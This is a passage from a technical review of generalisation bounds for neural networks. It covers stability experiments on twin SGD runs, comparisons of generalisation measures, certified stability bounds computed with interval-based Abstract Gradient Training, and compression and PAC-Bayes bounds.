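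Path bounds also do not explain why SGD would find paths with small gradient variance and flat end points, as Neu and colleagues say of their own results. They doubt that anyone will prove matching lower bounds, and describe their work as a first step.

Path quantities can still be useful during training. Wang and Mao found that gradient dispersion went through three phases, most clearly when some labels were wrong. It fell while training and test accuracy rose together, climbed to a peak as the two accuracies separated, then fell again. The low point between the first two phases roughly marks where memorisation starts, before training accuracy reaches its maximum.

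Wang and Mao used this in a clipping rule. Whenever the current gradient is longer than the gradient a fixed number of steps earlier, the rule shortens it to a set fraction of that earlier length. When 20% of the MNIST labels in both the training and test sets were random, the rule kept test accuracy at about 80%, close to the maximum possible 82%. They also turned the curvature part of the bound into a training penalty on the average rise in loss when Gaussian noise perturbs the weights. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-100, the penalty raised test accuracy from 72.2% to 75.1% but required eleven forward passes per update.

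## Measuring and certifying the stability of an actual training run

Anyone with enough computing time can measure the effect of swapping one training example by training the same network twice, on data sets that differ only in that example, and comparing the results. Hardt and colleagues did this in the paper that introduced the SGD bounds, and the two runs stayed much closer together than the bounds guarantee.

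### Twin runs on real networks

They removed a random example from a training set and called the rest S. Substituting the removed example for a random member of S gave S′. They trained on both sets with the same random seed, recorded the distance between the two versions of each layer after every 100 updates, and measured training and test error once per epoch. The experiments covered four data sets:

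- MNIST, with two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, trained on batches of 60.
- CIFAR-10, with three convolutional layers, constant step sizes and no regularisation or data augmentation. The network reached a test error below 20%.
- ImageNet, with AlexNet. Here they found no settings that performed reasonably without augmentation, regularisation and dropout.
- Penn Treebank, a text collection with 929,000 training words, with a two-layer recurrent network (an LSTM) that predicts words.

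The distance grew sublinearly with the number of steps, even where the theorem allows exponential growth. A curvature of 2/α gives a worst-case expansion factor of 3 per step, at which the distance could grow by a factor of 5 × 10^47 between consecutive recordings.

Slow growth in the distance is not enough for a useful bound, because the bound also depends on how much the loss can change over that distance. In the small MNIST network of Kuzborskij and Lampert, gradient norms reached 78.72, so a distance of 0.013 allows the loss to change by 1.

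As expected from the burn-in argument, the two AlexNet runs diverged considerably less when the differing example came at the end of every epoch than when it came at the beginning. From the second epoch on, these arrangements are nearly the same, since both use the example once per epoch. Most of the difference must therefore come from the first epoch, when putting the example last keeps the runs identical until almost the end of the epoch.

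Halving the step size roughly halved the generalisation gap, most clearly on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, network size mattered much less than step size. On MNIST, training with squared loss instead of logarithmic loss somewhat reduced both the gap and the parameter divergence.

Runs whose parameters end far apart can still have similar losses, so requiring a small parameter distance is stricter than stability needs. Scale-invariant networks, whose predictions stay the same when the weights are multiplied by a positive number, are an example. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, prove that training them with a constant step size and constant weight decay gives the same predictor at every step as training them with an exponentially growing step size and a matching weight decay schedule. The growing schedule can enlarge the weights of both twin runs, and the distance between them, without changing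 any predictions.

In Hardt and colleagues' experiments, the parameter distance and the generalisation gap nevertheless tended to rise together, but this is weak evidence of a link because both usually rise as training continues. Swapping a random training example also tests only a typical case, and the worst case can be very different. Feldman and Zhang trained 4,000 networks on CIFAR-100 and found that, for some images, removing that one image from the training set changes the expected loss on it by almost the maximum.

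### Which measurements track the gap

Researchers have also looked for quantities from a single run that predict its generalisation gap. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) compared more than 40 of them. The main experiment used 2,187 convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, one for every combination of three values for each of seven settings: batch size, dropout, step size, depth, width, weight decay and optimiser.

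They scored each measure with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of networks that the measure ranks in the same order as the gap, minus the share that it ranks in the opposite order. A measure unrelated to the gap scores about 0, but one that only detected a network's depth would score 0.362. They therefore also calculated τ among networks that differ in one setting and averaged the results over all seven settings, which reduces the depth measure's score to 0.11.

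| Measure | τ | Controlled score |
|---|---|---|
| Steps until the training loss reaches 0.1 | −0.264 | −0.279 |
| Steps from a loss of 0.1 to 0.01 | −0.088 | −0.016 |
| Gradient variance after one epoch | 0.070 | 0.098 |
| Gradient variance at the end of training | 0.311 | 0.292 |
| Sharpness relative to the size of the weights | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| Bound based on the layers' spectral norms | −0.537 | −0.434 |
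| Number of parameters | −0.175 | −0.154 |
| True gap plus random noise of 0.02 | 0.714 | 0.487 |

Sharpness here depends on how far a worst-case perturbation can move the weights before the training error reaches 10%. It did best among these measures, ranking about 74% of pairs correctly. The variance of the gradients at the end of training scored positively for all seven settings. It scored 0.452 for batch size alone, whereas Peng and colleagues found that a sum of gradient variances over the whole run changed in the wrong direction when the batch size varied.

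The step count is the measure closest to the stability bounds, but its correlation with the generalisation gap has the opposite sign to the one they predict. Networks that took more steps to reach a loss of 0.1 tended to have smaller gaps. Much of this correlation comes from dropout and small batches, which were associated with both more steps and smaller gaps.

Hardt and colleagues also found that larger steps gave larger generalisation gaps, while Jiang and colleagues found that they usually gave smaller ones. The results differ because the two experiments stopped training at different points. Hardt and colleagues compared runs after the same number of epochs, when a run with smaller steps has fitted less of its training set and so has less room for a gap. Jiang and colleagues stopped every run at a training loss of about 0.01. A stability bound that rises with the total step size can describe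 the first comparison, but it does little to explain why one fully trained network generalises better than another.

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, argue against averaging the scores, because a theory is only as strong as its weakest prediction and an average hides the failures. They tested 24 measures on pairs of settings that differ in one respect: step size, width, depth, training set size, or dataset (CIFAR-10 or SVHN). They trained ten networks with different seeds for each setting, then checked whether each measure predicted which setting had the larger generalisation gap.

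Each of the 24 measures had at least one pair of settings for which its prediction was wrong for all seeds. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data, although some bounds based on weight norms grew with the data. Many measures were wrong in most comparisons of depth. Changing the width rarely changed the generalisation gap by more than the noise (328 of 4,000 comparisons).

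Some measures also respond to changes that barely affect the network's accuracy. Zhang and Louis trained a ResNet-50 on Fashion-MNIST and calculated its path norm, which measures the size of the weights along all paths through the network. On small training sets, with a step size of 0.01, the path norm was about 10⁵ for SGD with momentum and about 0.1 for Adam. Lowering Adam's step size to 0.001 raised it to between 10⁵ and 10⁶. Test error hardly changed across these settings.

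### From one data set to the expected gap

Measurements of this kind cannot guarantee anything about a training run. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026), in *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, compute limits that hold for every possible neighbouring data set, without assuming convexity, smoothness or a value for L. They fix the algorithm's random choices in advance. For an observed training set S they then define

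ε(S) = sup_{i, z′, z} |f(A(S); z) − f(A(S^(i)); z)|,

where S^(i) is S with any example z′ in place of z_i. This is uniform stability without the maximum over training sets. A milder version averages over test points z drawn from D, but still takes the worst replacement for each of them:

ε̂(S) = max_i E_z sup_{z′} [ f(A(S); z) − f(A(S^(i)); z) ].

The expected generalisation gap is at most the average of either quantity over training sets. A practitioner has only one training set, however, and ε(S) could be small there and large on most others. The paper solves this with a smoothing technique from differential privacy. Let d(S, S*) be the number of examples in which two data sets differ, and define

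B(S) = sup_{S*} ε(S*) e^{−β d(S, S*)}.

Here β is a smoothing parameter and has nothing to do with curvature. B(S) is at least ε(S), and an unstable data set S* counts for less the further it is from S. Changing one example changes every distance d by at most 1, so it changes ln B by at most β. McDiarmid's inequality then shows that, with probability at least 1 − p, the average of ln B exceeds the observed value by at most β√((n/2) ln(1/p)). Passing from the average of ln B to the average of B costs another factor of at most e^{nβ²/8}. The theorem follows:

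expected gap ≤ B(S) · exp( β√((n/2) ln(1/p)) + nβ²/8 ).

For a fixed β the last factor explodes as n grows. With β = c/√n it becomes

exp( c√(½ ln(1/p)) + c²/8 ),

which doesn't depend on n. For c = 1 and 95% confidence, the exponent is 1.224 + 0.125 and the factor is 3.85. At 99% confidence it is 5.2, and for c = 2 at 95% it is 19. (The paper also writes the factor with c²/8 under the square root, which gives 3.57 for c = 1, but its theorem gives 3.85.)

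If every data set has stability at most C/n, the bound is 3.85C/n, which keeps the classical rate. If stability instead worsens in proportion to the number of replaced examples, the bound is about 1.4C/√n. For SGD on smooth convex losses, the paper claims to recover the bound of Hardt and colleagues by averaging over the replaced position i. But both definitions take the worst position, so the claim holds only if every example receives the same total step size, as happens after whole epochs at a constant step size.

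The smoothing makes the result depend on the data. With 500 examples in two classes, changing half the labels takes 250 replacements, and the smoothing multiplies instability at that distance by about 0.00001. Training on random labels can therefore be very unstable without making the bound much worse, but stability on data sets close to S matters a great deal. Let M be the largest possible difference in loss, which is also a trivial bound on the generalisation gap. To improve on M with c = 1, a certificate has to limit the effect of up to about 1.35√n simultaneous replacements, which is 30 examples out of 500 or 300 out of 50,000.

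### Following every possible run at once

Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker bound the effect of k replacements using Abstract Gradient Training (AGT), which Sosnin and co-authors developed to certify training against tampered data, among other uses. AGT keeps a lower and an upper bound on every parameter, and these bounds form a box that contains the parameters of every run on a data set with at most k replacements.

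AGT updates the box in three stages at each training step. It first bounds the gradient on each known example for all parameters in the box, by doing the network's calculations with intervals. For instance, a weight between 1 and 2 and an input of 3 give a product between 3 and 6. It then allows for examples that someone might have replaced, whose gradients are limited only by gradient clipping. Finally, it moves each parameter's lower limit by the most negative possible update and its upper limit by the most positive one.

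After the last step, AGT runs each test point through the network using the whole box of weights, which gives a range for the loss on that point. The loss can differ between any two of the runs by at most the width of this range. For data sets k replacements away from S, the proof uses the box for k + 1 replacements, because the box must also cover their neighbours. A box for many replacements is also valid for fewer, so a few boxes are enough.

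The theorem also needs a finite M, which the paper gets from a box containing every parameter value that training could reach if all n examples were changed. Such a box exists because clipping limits how far each parameter can move. With step size 0.05 and clipping threshold 0.1, the limit is 0.005 per step, or 5 over 1,000 steps, whatever the data.

Intervals lose information about how quantities depend on each other. In the earlier model with one parameter and curvature h, suppose w lies between 1 and 2. A gradient step replaces w by (1 − αh)w + αz, which shrinks the range to a width of 1 − αh. But interval arithmetic treats w and its gradient as if they varied independently. It combines the smallest w with the largest gradient and the largest w with the smallest gradient, which gives a width of 1 + αh. For αh = 0.05, the interval would be about 17,000 times wider after 200 steps, while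 the real runs would have converged. Certified boxes can therefore expand even around a minimum, until clipping limits them.

Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker acknowledge that their bounds can become vacuous as networks get deeper or training gets longer. Larger batches help, and some variants of AGT avoid the loss of precision altogether but require much more computation.

### What the certificates achieve

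The certified networks were small. For ImageNet and the tweets, the certificate covered only a small classifier trained on features from a pretrained network.

| Data | Task | Certified network | Training examples | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons | Separate two interleaved crescents | 16 hidden units | 10 to 10,000 | 10 to 2,500 |
| MNIST, reduced to 50 features | Odd or even digit | 4 to 32 hidden units | 500 | 10 to 1,000 |
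| ImageNet, features from ResNet-18 | Animal or not | 1 to 5 layers of 16 units | 500 | 10 to 1,000 |
| Tweets, features from language models | Hate speech or not | 16 hidden units | 500 | 5 to 400 |

The language models were Gemma-4-E2B, Qwen-3.5-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. Across these tasks, the certified bounds were orders of magnitude tighter than analytic bounds with provable constants. They were also competitive with bounds that use measured constants, which are not guaranteed to hold. On half-moons, the Kuzborskij and Lampert bound with estimated constants was consistently smaller than the true gap. The certificates loosened with depth on ImageNet and tightened with smaller clipping thresholds in the language-model experiments. Computing the certified bound with 100 boxes took between 2 and 3.5 seconds for 500 examples and 100 steps.

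The half-moons experiment also illustrates an advantage of the averaged version. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker divided the plane into as many as 25 million cells to find the test point with the widest loss range, and that point lay far from where data usually occur.

The averaged version has limited practical value because its certificate must estimate the average width of the loss range from a validation set and add a margin for sampling error. With 1,000 validation points and 100 boxes, this margin is at least 0.019M. After multiplication by 3.85, the final bound cannot be below 0.075M, even if the network ignores its training data. The same 1,000 points would estimate the test loss directly to within 0.034M at the same overall confidence of 90%. The certificate also covers the training procedure, but it uses data inefficiently if the goal is only to measure a classifier's performance.

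Memorisation is a more basic obstacle. For any test image, the box must cover both training on that image with its correct label and training on it with a wrong one. If the network fits whichever label it is given, the 0–1 loss on the image ranges from 0 to 1, as in the earlier argument about changing one label. This is true of every test image, so even the averaged certificate is vacuous.

The definition of ε̂(S) is less pessimistic, because it counts only replacements that lower the loss. For an interpolating network and the 0–1 loss, ε̂(S) equals the test error, because training on a misclassified image lowers the loss on it from 1 to 0, and no replacement can lower the loss on an image the network already classifies correctly. The certificate loses this advantage because it uses the full width of the loss range.

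The half-moons settings allow little memorisation. With 1,600 examples, a step size of 0.05 and a clipping threshold of 0.1, replacing one example directly changes a full-batch update by at most 0.000006. Over 1,000 steps, these changes add up to at most about 0.006.

### Non-vacuous bounds from other methods

PAC-Bayes and compression bounds don't use stability. PAC-Bayes bounds, such as the temperature bound of Harel and colleagues, measure how far training moves the distribution of models from one fixed in advance. Compression is a special case. If a coding scheme fixed in advance compresses the trained network to b bits, there are at most 2^b such networks. The parameter-counting argument then applies with b in place of 32 bits per parameter, and the gap is at most √((b ln 2 + ln(1/p))/(2n)). For the 1,281,167 training images of ImageNet, a bound of 0.1 at 95% confidence requires a code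 of at most about 4.6 kilobytes. A ResNet-50 with 25.6 million parameters is 102 megabytes, about 22,000 times as much. Random labels have no short code, so the bound can be useful for true labels and vacuous for random ones.

This approach has been applied to very large models. Than and Phan (2025) report in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* that Lotfi and co-authors obtained non-vacuous bounds in 2024 for language models such as GPT-2 and LLaMA2, using quantisation, fine-tuning and compression. The guarantee then covers the modified model, not the original. Zhang and Louis report that the tightest compression bound they examined fails their robustness tests.

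Than and Phan claim to bound the error of unmodified networks. They divide the input space into 200 regions without using the training set and count the training images in each region. Their theorem adds a term based on these counts to the training error. They evaluate the bound on 30 networks trained on ImageNet, with up to 645 million parameters. With their best choice of regions, the bounds are between 30% and 46%, and the test errors are between 12% and 30%.

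But the added term does not depend on the network. It is 26.5 percentage points for all 30 networks, so the bound ranks them by training error alone. (For nine of them, the published results list the bound of a different network.) The theorem cannot hold for networks that depend on their training data, because the same term would apply to random labels. Inception V3 trained on randomly labelled ImageNet had a training error of 4.8%, so the formula bounds its test error at 31%, but its actual test error was 99.9%. The proof replaces the trained network with a fixed one and averages over networks afterwards, which ignores the dependence between the network and its training examples. For a network that was fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality already gives a margin of 0.1 percentage points.

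A bound by Valle-Pérez and Louis does distinguish between true and random labels. It depends on the probability P that a network with random weights fits the whole training set. A function with test error e fits n independent examples with probability (1 − e)^n. If P is much larger than that, most of the random networks that fit the data must have an error below e. The bound is therefore roughly

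1 − P^{1/n}.

If P is e^{−3,000} for 60,000 examples, the bound is about 5%. For random labels in two classes, P averages 2^{−n}, and the bound is 50%, which is the true error.

In more than 1,000 experiments with 19 architectures and five image data sets, Valle-Pérez and Louis found that the bound was non-vacuous and tracked the effects of architecture, training set size and the difficulty of the data. They leave open how rigorous the bound is and how much computation it needs. Zhang and Louis note that it is calculated from a Gaussian process approximation to the network, which cannot represent feature learning. The bound applies to a random network that fits the data, so it has the same value for every optimiser and step size.
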